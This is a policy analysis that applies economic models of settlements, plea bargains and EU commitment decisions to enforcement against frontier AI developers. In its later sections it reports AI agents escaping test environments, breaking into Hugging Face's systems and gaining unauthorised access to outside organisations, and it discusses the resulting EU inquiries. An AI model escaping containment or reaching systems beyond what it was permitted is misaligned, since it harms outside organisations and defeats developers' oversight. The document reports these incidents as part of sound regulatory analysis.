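Suppose F = 10 and c = 20, so certain proof would cost 10, the same as the penalty, and the best effort is g/2. The enforcer has 100 cases, and 60 of the companies are guilty, so the probability of guilt, x, is 0.6. If the enforcer never makes offers, g is also 0.6. It then investigates until it has a 0.30 chance of proving each breach, so a guilty company expects to pay 3.0.

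Now suppose the enforcer offers to settle for 2.5. If all 60 guilty companies accepted, the enforcer would know that the rest were innocent and would stop investigating, so any one of the 60 would do better to refuse. If none of them accepted, the enforcer would investigate at 0.30 as before, and they would all prefer to pay 2.5. In equilibrium, 20 of the guilty companies accept and 40 refuse. Half of the 80 companies that refuse are then guilty, so g is 0.5 and a is 0.25. A guilty company does equally well by paying 2.5 or by taking a 25% chance of paying 10.

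The enforcer picks the offer that nets it the most. A higher offer earns more from each company that accepts, but fewer accept. Franzoni's solution, when proof is this expensive, is

**q(x) = (F²/c) × (1 − √((1 − x)/(1 + x)))**

Here F²/c is 5 and the square root is 0.5, so the best offer is 2.5. It nets the enforcer 100 in total, compared with about 93 from an offer of 2.0 and 97 from an offer of 2.8.

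| 100 companies, 60 of them guilty | No settlement | Settlement offer of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that settle | 0 | 20 |
| Companies investigated | 100 | 80 |
| Chance of proving a guilty company's breach | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A guilty company's expected payment | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Total penalties and settlements | 180 | 150 |
| Spending on investigations | 90 | 50 |
| Net recovery | 90 | 100 |

The enforcer collects 30 less but spends 40 less, so it is better off. Every guilty company is better off too, so neither side has any reason to object to the arrangement. The public is worse off, because companies that have not yet decided whether to comply can see that a breach has become cheaper.

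The company has no bargaining power in this model, since it can't make a counteroffer. It still gets a discount because, once the 20 guilty companies settle, innocent companies make up a larger share of those that remain. The enforcer then has less reason to investigate that group, so a guilty company expects to lose less by refusing to settle, and the enforcer can't charge more than that expected loss for a settlement.

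A binding promise would solve the problem. If the enforcer could commit to investigating every refusal at 0.30, it could ask for just under 3.0 and all 60 guilty companies would accept. It would collect about 180, spend 36 investigating the 40 innocent companies, and net about 144. But once the guilty companies had accepted, the enforcer would know that the other 40 were innocent, and it would not spend the 36 unless it was bound to.

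### From a lower payment to more violations

The table holds the share of guilty companies at 60%, but companies decide whether to breach based on what they expect to pay. Suppose the enforcer takes up every case and a breach is worth 2.5 to a company. As in the inspection game, the violation rate settles where a guilty company expects to pay 2.5, because companies are then indifferent between breaching and complying.

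Without settlement, that requires a 0.25 chance of proof, and the enforcer chooses that level of effort when half the companies are guilty. With settlement, the best offer reaches 2.5 only when 60% are guilty, so allowing settlement raises the violation rate from 50% to 60%. The enforcer's net recovery from 100 companies also rises, from 62.5 to 100, so an office that judged itself by net recovery would think it was doing much better.

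Franzoni also worked out when the savings from settlement justify the extra violations, defining the loss to society as the harm from breaches minus the enforcer's net recovery. In this example, settlement is worthwhile only if a breach causes less than 3.75 in harm, which is 1.5 times the company's gain. If the harm is ten times the company's gain, settlement is worthwhile only where enforcement is so weak that about 95% of companies would violate the rule anyway.

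In an extension of the model, companies gain different amounts from a breach, and the penalty rises with the gain. The companies facing the largest penalties then settle. The remaining cases involve innocent companies and smaller offenders, so the enforcer has even less reason to investigate them thoroughly.

Reinganum (1988), in *Plea Bargaining and Prosecutorial Discretion*, reached a related conclusion with a model in which only the prosecutor knows how strong the evidence is and only the defendant knows whether he is guilty. The prosecutor drops the cases that are too likely to involve an innocent person, and in the others the size of the offer reveals the strength of the evidence. Reinganum showed that unlimited discretion may harm society because a prosecutor who is free to choose at every stage will do whatever looks best at that stage, and defendants know it. Removing some of the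 prosecutor's options, such as by limiting bargains, could therefore do some good.

### Legal costs and innocent companies

Settlement can weaken deterrence even when guilt is not in doubt. A defendant settles only if that costs less than a trial, so a company that expects to settle has less to lose from an accident and takes less care to prevent one. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1988), in *The deterrent effects of settlements and trials*, were the first to analyse this effect. They found that a state could sometimes do better by forbidding settlement in a random share of cases.

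An example in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's earlier paper, *A Note on Optimal Public Enforcement with Settlements and Litigation Costs* (1986), helps in judging how large the effect is. The fine is $17,500, the defendant has a 50% chance of losing at trial, and each side's legal costs are $2,500. The defendant therefore expects a trial to cost $11,250, made up of $8,750 in fines and $2,500 in legal costs. The two sides settle for $8,750, which is half the maximum fine only because the defendant has an even chance of winning. Settling saves the defendant the $2,500 in legal costs, or 22% of what it would otherwise expect to lose.

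The simplest response is to raise the penalty until settling is as bad for the defendant as a trial would have been. That works in the 1988 model, but it has a drawback when courts make mistakes, as Friedman and Wickelgren (2003) show in *Chilling, Settlement, and the Accuracy of the Legal System*. In their model, as in Franzoni's, a plaintiff puts less effort into a case after a refusal to settle. This also makes the verdict less accurate, because effort uncovers more evidence against a guilty defendant than against an innocent one.

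Suppose that thorough investigations lead to liability for 60% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones, and hasty investigations lead to liability for 40% and 8%. With thorough investigations and a penalty of 100, a guilty company expects to pay 60 and an innocent one 10. With hasty investigations, the penalty has to rise to 150 to keep the guilty company's expected payment at 60, which raises the innocent company's to 12. Some innocent companies will respond by giving up useful activities that a court might mistake for dangerous ones.

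### When a higher penalty backfires

In Franzoni's model, the enforcer can spend as much on a case as the returns justify, but most public offices have fixed budgets. Mongrain and Roberts (2009), in *Plea bargaining with budgetary constraints*, found that a higher statutory penalty can reduce deterrence when the enforcer's budget is fixed.

When a defendant pleads guilty in return for a reduced penalty, the prosecutor's office can spend more time on its remaining trials and is more likely to win them. A higher statutory penalty makes each trial victory more valuable, so the office plea-bargains more cases to prepare better for the few that are left. If it cares only about the penalties it secures, it will stop before the average penalty falls. But many prosecutors also care about their conviction rate, and every guilty plea counts as a conviction, so they may bargain past that point.

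To illustrate their argument, suppose an office has ten defendants and ten units of effort. It can spend two units on each of five trials and win 50% of them, or five units on each of two trials and win 70%. The other defendants plead guilty in return for the penalty they would expect at trial, minus the effort their trial would have taken. Counting guilty pleas, the conviction rate is 75% with five trials and 94% with two. The office will accept an average penalty up to 0.95 lower to get the higher rate.

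| Statutory penalty | Average penalty with five trials | Average penalty with two trials | Office's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Five trials |
| 11 | 4.5 | 3.7 | Two trials |

Raising the statutory penalty from 10 to 11 lowers the average penalty from 4.0 to 3.7. When the penalty is higher, the office loses less by holding fewer trials, so its concern for its conviction rate leads it to hold fewer.

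The evidence on what prosecutors want is mixed. Mongrain and Roberts cite research showing that federal prosecutors' later careers benefit from the total prison time they secure but not from their conviction rates. They also cite a study that found that elected prosecutors have higher conviction rates than appointed ones, which may mean that prosecutors expect voters to reward convictions. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are all elected.

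There is better evidence that bargaining can reduce penalties a lot. After Alaska banned plea bargaining in 1975, sentences rose by 53% for a group of crimes that included burglary and larceny, and by 117% for a group that included fraud and forgery, according to research that Mongrain and Roberts cite. If the ban caused the whole increase, sentences in the second group had been less than half as long as they would have been without bargaining. The research compares one state before and after the ban and measures only sentences, so it can't show whether the discounts had led to more crime.

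### When settling does little harm, or helps

Franzoni's result depends heavily on the cost of proof, c. If c is 4 instead of 20 and 60% of companies are guilty, the enforcer can credibly threaten to prove every breach and can ask for the full penalty of 10 as a settlement. Once companies adjust, the violation rate is 10% without settlement and about 10.5% with it. A higher penalty has a similar effect. If c stays at 20 but the penalty doubles to 20, the rates are 12.5% without settlement and about 13.3% with it.

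The enforcer can also ask for a larger settlement if it chooses cases well. In another extension of Franzoni's model, guilty companies are more likely than innocent ones to be investigated. Suppose 20% of companies are guilty, and the enforcer investigates 60% of the guilty companies and 10% of the innocent ones. Then 60% of the companies it investigates are guilty, and it can ask for 2.5. If it picked cases at random, it could ask for only about 0.9. The same information that raises p_b above p_c therefore also raises S.

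Settlement can even strengthen deterrence if it leads more victims to sue. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, gives the example of a victim who suffers $100,000 in harm. The victim must spend $45,000 on lawyers and evidence before settling or going to trial, and a trial would cost another $60,000. Without the option to settle, the victim would lose $5,000 by suing, so doesn't sue, and the injurer pays nothing. If the two sides can settle for $90,000, the victim sues and the injurer has a reason to be careful. But if the preparation costs only $20,000, the victim would have sued anyway, and settlement just reduces the injurer's total cost from $165,000, including legal costs, to $90,000.

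A public office faces a similar choice when it decides whether to start an expensive investigation. Settling lowers S, but an office that can settle may open more cases, which raises p_b. In the earlier example, where a breach was worth 50, halving the sanction made the breach profitable. The office could restore deterrence by raising p_b from 0.5 to 0.7, provided it did not also pursue more innocent companies. According to Friedman and Wickelgren, settlement increases deterrence in the published version of Franzoni's model when the prosecutor has a fixed total budget, because the money saved on some cases pays for others.

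An enforcer that is likely to lose at trial also gives up less than it seems to by settling below the statutory maximum. If a court has a 30% chance of accepting a claim worth $1 million, a trial would produce $300,000 in penalties on average. A company might well settle for more than that, say $400,000, to avoid legal bills and the disclosure of internal documents. Losing at trial could also weaken the enforcer's later cases, because other companies would learn that the rule doesn't cover this kind of conduct.

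Franzoni's and Shavell's models assume that nobody in the negotiation cares about deterrence. Shavell defends this assumption for private lawsuits because the benefits of deterrence go mostly to strangers and a single case rarely changes much. The assumption fits a public enforcer less well, and Mongrain and Roberts allow for a prosecutor who wants to maximise deterrence. In the first worked example, suppose the office put an extra value of 2 on each breach it proved because proving it would help deter other companies. The office would investigate at 0.30 even if only half of the companies that refused were guilty, and guilty companies would be willing to settle for 3.0.

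Real enforcers probably fall in between. State and federal enforcers bring in billions of dollars a year from settlements and judgments, and Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that financial incentives can lead agencies to favor lucrative cases. They consider such incentives undesirable for an agency that is likely to enforce too much, but think they might prompt one that enforces too little to do more.

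### Applying the models to frontier developers

None of these economists was writing about AI developers, so applying their models to one is an inference. The most useful comparison is probably between the penalty and the cost of proving a breach, and the result differs under each law.

Proving that a developer ignored its own safety framework could easily cost California's attorney general more than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Under Franzoni's assumptions, the office could not credibly threaten a thorough investigation to collect that fine. But if skipping some tests is worth $58 million to the developer, as in the earlier illustration, a single fine would not deter it even if the office always collected the full amount, so settling the case would lose almost no deterrence.

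In the EU, the maximum fine for the same developer would be $600 million, and investigating its testing records would cost far less. Even if the European Commission valued each dollar of fines at only ten cents, the fine would probably be worth more to it than proving the breach would cost. Franzoni's effect should therefore be small. The greater danger is that the Commission has too few technical staff to run the investigation, however much it is willing to spend.

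The effect is largest when enforcement deters some companies but not most. Suits under consumer-protection law could fall in that range, since the penalties California is seeking from OpenAI could come to $400,000 or $500 million depending on how the court counts violations. A developer and the state would both have to guess how the court will count when deciding whether to settle such a case.

A frontier developer can also make proof more expensive. In the worked example, doubling c from 20 to 40 cuts the best settlement offer from 2.5 to 1.25, so a guilty company would pay up to 1.25 for that reduction. Large companies can raise c by contesting subpoenas, redacting documents and hiring experts to dispute what a safety test measured. Mongrain and Roberts make the related point that criminal defendants have more reason to spend heavily on a trial when the penalty is high. An outside audit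 makes proof less expensive, and if it halved c to 10, the enforcer could ask for 5.0.

How much the enforcer already knows depends on the kind of breach. After a public incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI itself traced to its own testing, nobody needs an investigation to establish whose models were responsible. When x is 1, Franzoni's formula gives an offer of 5.0, which equals what a guilty company would expect to pay without a settlement, so the discount disappears. With a less visible breach, an outsider may have little idea whether a developer completed a test properly. A dispute over wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, fits the model poorly because investigation can't determine what an ambiguous sentence means.

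The assumption that innocent companies always refuse to settle is doubtful for AI developers. A developer that had kept its commitments might pay a modest sum to avoid a year of hearings about its unreleased models, while a guilty one with a large legal budget might fight to avoid a damaging precedent. If innocent and guilty companies refuse about equally often, the enforcer learns little from a refusal and has no reason to investigate less. Settlement then does less to weaken deterrence through reduced investigation, the effect Franzoni identified, but innocent companies end up paying, which also weakens deterrence.

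The credibility of an attorney general's threat to go to trial also depends on the office's other work. A Cato Institute article on plea bargaining points out that a prosecutor can credibly threaten any one defendant with trial but doesn't have the resources to try them all. A second developer negotiating with California in late 2026 might reasonably doubt that the office could run another case as large as the one against OpenAI. But the reputation the office gained from one expensive trial could still help it in later negotiations.

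Settlements in these models are also purely monetary, but the most important terms of a settlement with a frontier developer may concern how it tests its AI systems. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for instance, required an internal safety and security committee. Such terms can be worth far more to the public than a $1 million fine, but they deter a breach only by what they cost the developer. Suppose a settlement requires new tests that cost the developer $2 million and prevent $50 million in expected harm. The attorney general has good reason to accept it, but a different developer considering a breach worth $58 million would count only the $2 million as a penalty. If the settlement requires only the tests that the developer had already promised, the breach costs it almost nothing beyond its legal bills.

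## Closing a case in exchange for commitments: the EU procedure

Unlike the settlements in the economists' models, a commitment decision in the European Union may let a developer end a case without paying anything. The decision makes the developer's promised safeguards binding. The AI Act's procedure for these decisions closely follows one in EU competition law, which the European Commission has used since 2004 with companies suspected of abusing their market power.

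As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers it was questioning. The best evidence on how the procedure might affect developers therefore comes from competition law.

### From a request for information to a binding promise

A case normally begins with questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. A developer that ignores a formal request under Article 91 of the Act, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine for that alone.

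If the answers leave doubts, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission require the developer to hand over source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or to give evaluators the same access as its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. These powers should reduce the cost of proving a breach, which in Franzoni's model lets an enforcer demand more in a settlement.

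The European Commission's next step is usually to request action. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models).

Before making any of these requests, the AI Office may invite the developer to a structured dialogue, a formal negotiation about what to change. If the developer offers safeguards against a systemic risk during the dialogue, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Only providers of models with systemic risk can close a case this way. A developer whose only failing was a missing document would have no such safeguards to offer.

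The Commission can instead fine the developer under Article 101. It must first open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.

One advantage the implementing regulation gives the Commission in the bargaining is the power, under Article 5, to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission can use this power only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer could lose a valuable lead within days of such an order, while a fine might take years.

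The second advantage is that a developer can't escape a fine just by keeping the talks going. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but every information request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years. If a breach ended in July 2026 and the Commission invited the developer to talks in January 2027, it would have until January 2032. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time when a case is before the EU's Court of Justice.

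### The fine for breaking a binding commitment

The AI Act's clause on commitments follows Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on enforcing competition rules. Article 9 lets the Commission make a company's offered commitments binding and conclude that there are "no longer grounds for action". The two procedures differ most in what happens if the company then breaks its commitments.

| | Competition law | AI Act |
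|---|---|---|
| Who makes the offer | The company under investigation | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
| When it makes the offer | After the Commission's preliminary assessment | During a structured dialogue |
| What the decision does | Makes the commitments binding and closes the case | Makes the commitments binding and declares no further grounds for action |
| If the company breaks them | The Commission can reopen the case or impose a fine of up to 10% of turnover | The Commission can reopen the case |

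In competition law, Article 23(2)(c) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission fine a company for breaking a binding commitment without proving the original infringement. The Commission used this power to fine Microsoft in 2013.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not list breaking a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. The closest ground is failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure. But the developer offers the commitment and the Commission accepts it, and the implementing regulation mentions requested measures and binding commitments separately. A court that interprets penalty provisions narrowly might well side with the developer.

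Reopening the case is the safer option for the Commission. Article 6 of the implementing regulation allows it when a developer breaks its commitments, when the Commission relied on misleading information, or when the model's systemic risks change significantly. But the Commission would then have to prove a breach of the Act itself, possibly with evidence several years old.

The missing ground could greatly reduce the fine a developer expects for breaking its commitments. Suppose the maximum fine is $600 million. If the Commission only had to prove that the developer broke its commitments, and had a 90% chance of doing so, the expected fine would be up to $540 million. If the Commission had to prove the original breach, with a 40% chance of success, the expected fine would be at most $240 million.

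Article 101 also doesn't say whether the commitments the Commission must consider when it sets a fine should raise or lower the amount. Presumably only commitments the developer kept would reduce the fine.

It is also unclear how serious a breach can be and still end without a fine. A recital in Regulation 1/2003 describes commitment decisions as inappropriate where the Commission intends to impose a fine. Article 93 of the AI Act contains no such limit, so the Commission could apparently accept commitments instead of a fine even for a grave breach.

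### How commitments change the incentive to comply

Critics of commitment decisions worry that companies will try dubious practices because they know they can close a case by offering commitments. Supporters answer that a quick, certain fix is better than years of litigation. *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments* (Polo and Rey, 2022) compares enforcement with and without commitments in a model with one company and one enforcer.

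The company is considering a practice, such as exclusive contracts with retailers, that may be good or bad for the public. The company knows which it is. The enforcer knows only the probability that it is good. Events happen in this order:

1. The company learns what the practice would cost to adopt and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The enforcer sees the practice and opens a case.
3. The company may offer a commitment, which can be anything from a small change to giving up the practice. A commitment that removes 30% of the harm also removes 30% of the profit.
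4. The enforcer accepts the offer, investigates, or closes the case.

The enforcer and the company share the total cost k of an investigation. If the practice is bad, it does harm L, and an enforcer that investigates finds proof with probability ρ. If it finds proof, it bans the practice and fines the company. The enforcer never finds proof against a good practice.

Let λ be the enforcer's estimate that a practice is good, given that the company went ahead with it. Investigating prevents harm of (1 − λ)ρL on average, so it is worth the cost when

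**λ < 1 − k/(ρL)**

In an invented example, a practice earns a company 100, less an adoption cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A bad practice does harm of 200, and a good one benefits the public by 50. An investigation costs 40, of which the company pays 10. If the practice is bad, the investigation finds proof half the time, and the fine is 60. The enforcer investigates if it puts the chance that the practice is good below the threshold of 1 − 40/(0.5 × 200), or 60%.

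An investigation costs a company with a good practice 10 in expenses. A company with a bad practice pays the same 10 and also has a 50% chance of losing 160 in profit and fines, so it loses 90 on average.

Suppose there are 100 such companies and 90 of the practices are bad. Without commitments, 9 companies with bad practices and 9 with good ones go ahead. The enforcer sees a 50% chance that any one of these practices is good, so it investigates all 18.

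Now suppose companies can offer commitments. If the enforcer knew that a practice was bad, an investigation would prevent 100 of harm on average and cost 40. The net benefit of 60 is 30% of the practice's harm, so the enforcer would accept a commitment that removed 30% of it. The company would lose 30 instead of 90. Because the company makes the offer, it can offer the minimum and keep the rest of the savings.

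Companies with good practices offer nothing. If every company with a bad practice made an offer, the enforcer would have no reason to investigate companies that made none, so some companies with bad practices would do better to offer nothing too. Much the same problem arises with Franzoni's settlements. In equilibrium, the enforcer investigates a third of the companies that make no offer, and a company with a bad practice expects to lose 30 whether or not it makes one.

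| 100 companies, 90 with a bad practice | No commitments | Commitments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigation for a company that offers nothing | 100% | 33% |
| Expected loss from enforcement, bad practice | 90 | 30 |
| Expected loss from enforcement, good practice | 10 | 3.3 |
| Bad practices that go ahead | 9 | 63 |
| Good practices that go ahead | 9 | 9.7 |
| Share of practices going ahead that are bad | 50% | 87% |

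Polo and Rey distinguish the deterrence effect, which is the change in how many companies go ahead at all, from the screening effect, which is the change in how well enforcement discourages bad practices in particular. In the example, commitments worsen both deterrence and screening, and the number of companies that go ahead rises from 18 to about 73. Polo and Rey prove that commitments reduce welfare whenever the model has an equilibrium of this kind. With these numbers, such an equilibrium exists if fewer than about 52% of the practices that companies consider are good.

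The result is more mixed when good practices are more common, say 55% of the total. Companies might then offer nothing, and enforcement would work as it did without commitments. Or every company might offer to remove 8% of the effects of its practice, and the enforcer would accept every offer. Companies with bad practices would lose 8 instead of about 20, and those with good ones would lose 8 instead of about 2. This weakens screening, and in this example it also leaves the public worse off. But investigations would be rare in such a case anyway, so a small loss for everyone may sometimes deter enough bad practices to be worthwhile.

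A case that begins with AI agents breaking into another company's systems seems closer to the first example, because an enforcer has good reason to suspect inadequate safeguards. If so, the model gives the Commission a reason to be wary of accepting commitments in such cases, even though a quick remedy is most tempting there.

In the model, a commitment reduces harm and profit in the same proportion, an assumption that fits AI safety badly. A better-sealed test environment, for example, might remove most of the danger while reducing a developer's profit only slightly. The Commission would have even more reason to accept such an offer, and other developers would have even less reason to fear a case.

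Polo and Rey suggest that enforcers could limit the damage by ignoring savings on investigations when they judge an offer. In the example, the enforcer would insist on removing 50% of the harm instead of 30%, and a company with a bad practice would lose 50. An official would have to reject an offer to remove 40% of the harm, even though an investigation would probably leave the public worse off.

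### Why a promise to refuse offers is hard to believe

In *Commitments in Antitrust*, Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2012) studied an authority that can announce in advance how often it will consider commitments. In their model, a company that offers commitments must stop the practice completely but pays no fine. Companies differ in how much they gain from the practice.

For example, suppose a company gains the same amount in each of three periods: before any investigation, during it, and after the decision. The authority investigates half of all practices, wins half of its cases, and imposes a fine of 110 when it wins. If a trial is the only option, the threat of a fine deters every company that gains less than 10 per period. If the authority considers commitments in half its cases, the threat deters only companies that gain less than about 6.

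If the authority always considers commitments, it deters nobody. Every company can adopt the practice, wait to see whether the authority investigates, and offer to stop if it does. Choné and colleagues call this a "wait-and-see strategy". Companies that gain more than about 37 per period from the practice make no offer, because they prefer to risk a trial.

If the authority knew what each company gained from the practice, its best policy would be to refuse commitments from companies that the prospect of a trial would have deterred and accept them from the rest. But that policy isn't credible, because once a company has started the practice, a commitment ends it sooner and more certainly than a trial, so the authority always prefers to accept. An attorney general deciding whether to settle faces the same time inconsistency. Choné and colleagues suggest that published guidelines and speeches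 might make the policy believable, although an authority can depart from a speech fairly easily.

In the model, always considering commitments is sometimes best for consumers. This happens when more profitable practices also do more harm, because the companies no longer deterred are then the least harmful ones. Releasing a powerful AI model months early might fit that pattern. Cutting corners on the security of an internal test probably doesn't, since it saves a developer little and could still do great damage.

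In *Optimal Enforcement of Competition Policy* (2018), Axel Gautier and Nicolas Petit found that an authority that can vary the commitments it asks for can treat companies differently according to the harm their practices cause, though this may still weaken deterrence. In their model, companies don't know whether the authority could establish an infringement in law, much as developers don't yet know how far the AI Act reaches. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano write in *Litigation and the Informational Value of Precedent* (2020) that an authority that uses commitments too widely risks imposing remedies on some companies that did nothing illegal, and accepting weaker remedies from others than a full decision would have required.

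### Lost precedents

The Commission can also issue a commitment decision without ruling on whether the company broke the law, so other companies learn little from it about what the law forbids.

Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano modelled this drawback in *Learning by litigating* (2021). In their model, a trial that reveals the true nature of a practice helps the authority and the courts judge similar practices more accurately later. They found that an authority that can choose freely uses commitments too often, because it focuses on saving the cost of a trial and neglects deterrence. If penalties are high enough, it also undervalues what it would learn from a trial. When penalties are low, commitments do less harm to society because litigation wouldn't have deterred much anyway.

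The compliance condition can show the value of a ruling. Suppose a clear ruling raised the chance of action after a breach from 0.5 to 0.6 and cut the chance of action against a compliant developer from 0.1 to 0.05. With a sanction of 100, breaking a commitment would then add 55 to the expected penalty instead of 40 for every developer the rule covers. An official deciding whether to accept one company's offer may give that benefit little weight.

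Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano give two examples from competition law. In 2015 the Commission brought a case against Hollywood studios and the broadcaster Sky UK over agreements that restricted pay-TV across borders. In 2019 it accepted commitments from all the companies and closed the case without resolving the main legal question. By contrast, after years of using commitments in disputes over patents essential to technical standards, the Commission issued a full decision against Motorola that clarified the law. It did not fine Motorola, and it has sometimes imposed only a symbolic fine, or none, when the law was unclear at the time of the conduct.

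### How often the Commission has accepted commitments

The Commission made 47 decisions on abuse of a dominant position between 2004 and 2013, and 27 of them (57%) ended in commitments, according to Polo and Rey. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano put the share at more than 70%. Both took their figures from the same 2014 policy brief by Mario Mariniello, so the difference may come from how they counted cases. On either figure, more than half of the cases ended without a fine. In the United States, consent decrees, which are also negotiated, resolve 70% to 80% of the Justice Department's antitrust cases, according to Choné and colleagues.

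These figures show how often authorities accept commitments, but they don't measure how many abuses go undeterred. Commitments may also be common because authorities use them for weaker cases, where a trial would have achieved little.

The Commission can refuse commitments, as it did in the case over Google's search engine. It opened the case in November 2010, after rivals complained that Google favoured its own services in search results. Google offered commitments in April 2013, revised them that October, and made a third offer in early 2014. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, at first said the third offer met his concerns, but changed his mind after complainants objected.

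In April 2015, under his successor, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission sent Google formal charges over its comparison-shopping service. It fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017 and called the decision a precedent for judging similar conduct. Refusing the offers therefore led to a large penalty and a clearer rule. But the fine came more than six years after the case began, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

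### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office's first requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security,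 including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, or that this could slip to January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

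The Act's coverage of the incidents is disputed. The Act exempts some research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no case.

According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, a model used only inside a company is generally outside the Act unless it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A developer whose model broke into an outside platform might struggle to show that the model affected nobody's rights.

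Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. This matters because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but might not require reports of future ones. In Stanciuc's account, the Commission could also argue that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

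OpenAI can also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the break-in at Hugging Face, because its agents broke in during July and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. The developers' duties under the Act had started a year earlier, but a court might not allow a fine for conduct that ended before the power existed. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate safeguards remained in place after August 2.

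This doubt improves the developers' bargaining position. In the Polo and Rey example, an enforcer with a 50% chance of proving a bad practice would accept a commitment that removed 30% of the harm. If there is also a 30% chance that a court rejects the whole case because of the research exemption, the chance of success falls to 35%, and the enforcer would accept a commitment that removed only 15% of the harm.

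The cost of an investigation matters in the same way. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced plans for more evaluation capacity by 2027, especially in cybersecurity (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). If the added capacity halved the cost of an investigation in the example, the minimum acceptable commitment would rise from 30% to 40%.

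If the Commission never opens proceedings, other developers will probably conclude that accidents in internal testing carry little risk of an EU fine. They might then keep their most dangerous models in the laboratory for longer and take less care there. Once it has opened proceedings, the Commission has to close them with a formal decision, which developers could at least interpret. A decision based on the research exemption would affect every developer, but developers could infer little about the next incident from one based on the facts of the case.

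Binding commitments could, within months, improve how both companies contain their models. But they would leave the research exemption unresolved, and other developers could reasonably expect the same treatment after a first incident. The expected sanction would then be little more than the cost of the promised safeguards. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking for safeguards well beyond those the companies have already announced, and by getting each company to accept in writing that breaking a commitment would count as ignoring a requested measure. A court might disagree, but the company would find it harder to argue otherwise later.

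A fine would almost certainly lead to a long court case, which the Commission could lose. But Article 101 requires the Commission to find an infringement before it can fine anyone, so it would have to explain publicly how the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. It could keep the fine small because the law was unclear, much as it did with Motorola, and later offenders could not use that excuse. If the Court of Justice then ruled that the Act doesn't cover internal testing, legislators would know what they had to change.

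## What happens when a company breaks its settlement

A settlement deters only if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. That is hard to arrange because, after a breach, the two sides again face the trial they settled to avoid, and they may well sign a second settlement instead. Economists call this renegotiation, and a company that expects it has less reason to keep its first settlement.

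### A game with two settlements

Suppose a developer has broken a safety commitment and the enforcer has a case with a penalty of 100. In the first period, they settle. The developer pays 40 immediately and promises safety reforms that will cost it another 40, and the enforcer suspends the case. In the second period, the developer either carries out the reforms or skips them. If it skips them, the enforcer has a 60% chance of finding out. If it does, it can revive the case or negotiate again.

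The enforcer would win at trial 70% of the time, so the expected penalty is 70. The trial would also cost the developer 10 and the enforcer 50. The developer therefore expects to lose 80, while the enforcer expects to gain 20. Both would prefer any new payment between 20 and 80 to a trial. If they meet halfway, the developer pays 50.

| | Developer expects a trial after a breach | Developer expects a new settlement |
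|---|---|---|
| Cost of carrying out the reforms | 40 | 40 |
| Expected cost of skipping them | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Developer's choice | Carries them out | Skips them |
| Expected cost of the whole settlement | 80 | 70 |

Renegotiation also weakens the deterrent against the original breach. In the earlier compliance example, a breach was worth 50, the chances of enforcement were 0.5 and 0.1, and R was 20. With a sanction of 80, the right side of the compliance condition is 52, so the developer keeps its commitment. If the prospect of renegotiation lowers the expected sanction to 70, the right side falls to 48 and the developer breaks the commitment.

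Demanding more reforms in the first settlement wouldn't help, because the developer would skip reforms that cost 600 just as readily, and its expected cost would still be 30. A larger payment at signing could restore the deterrent, but the public still wouldn't get the reforms.

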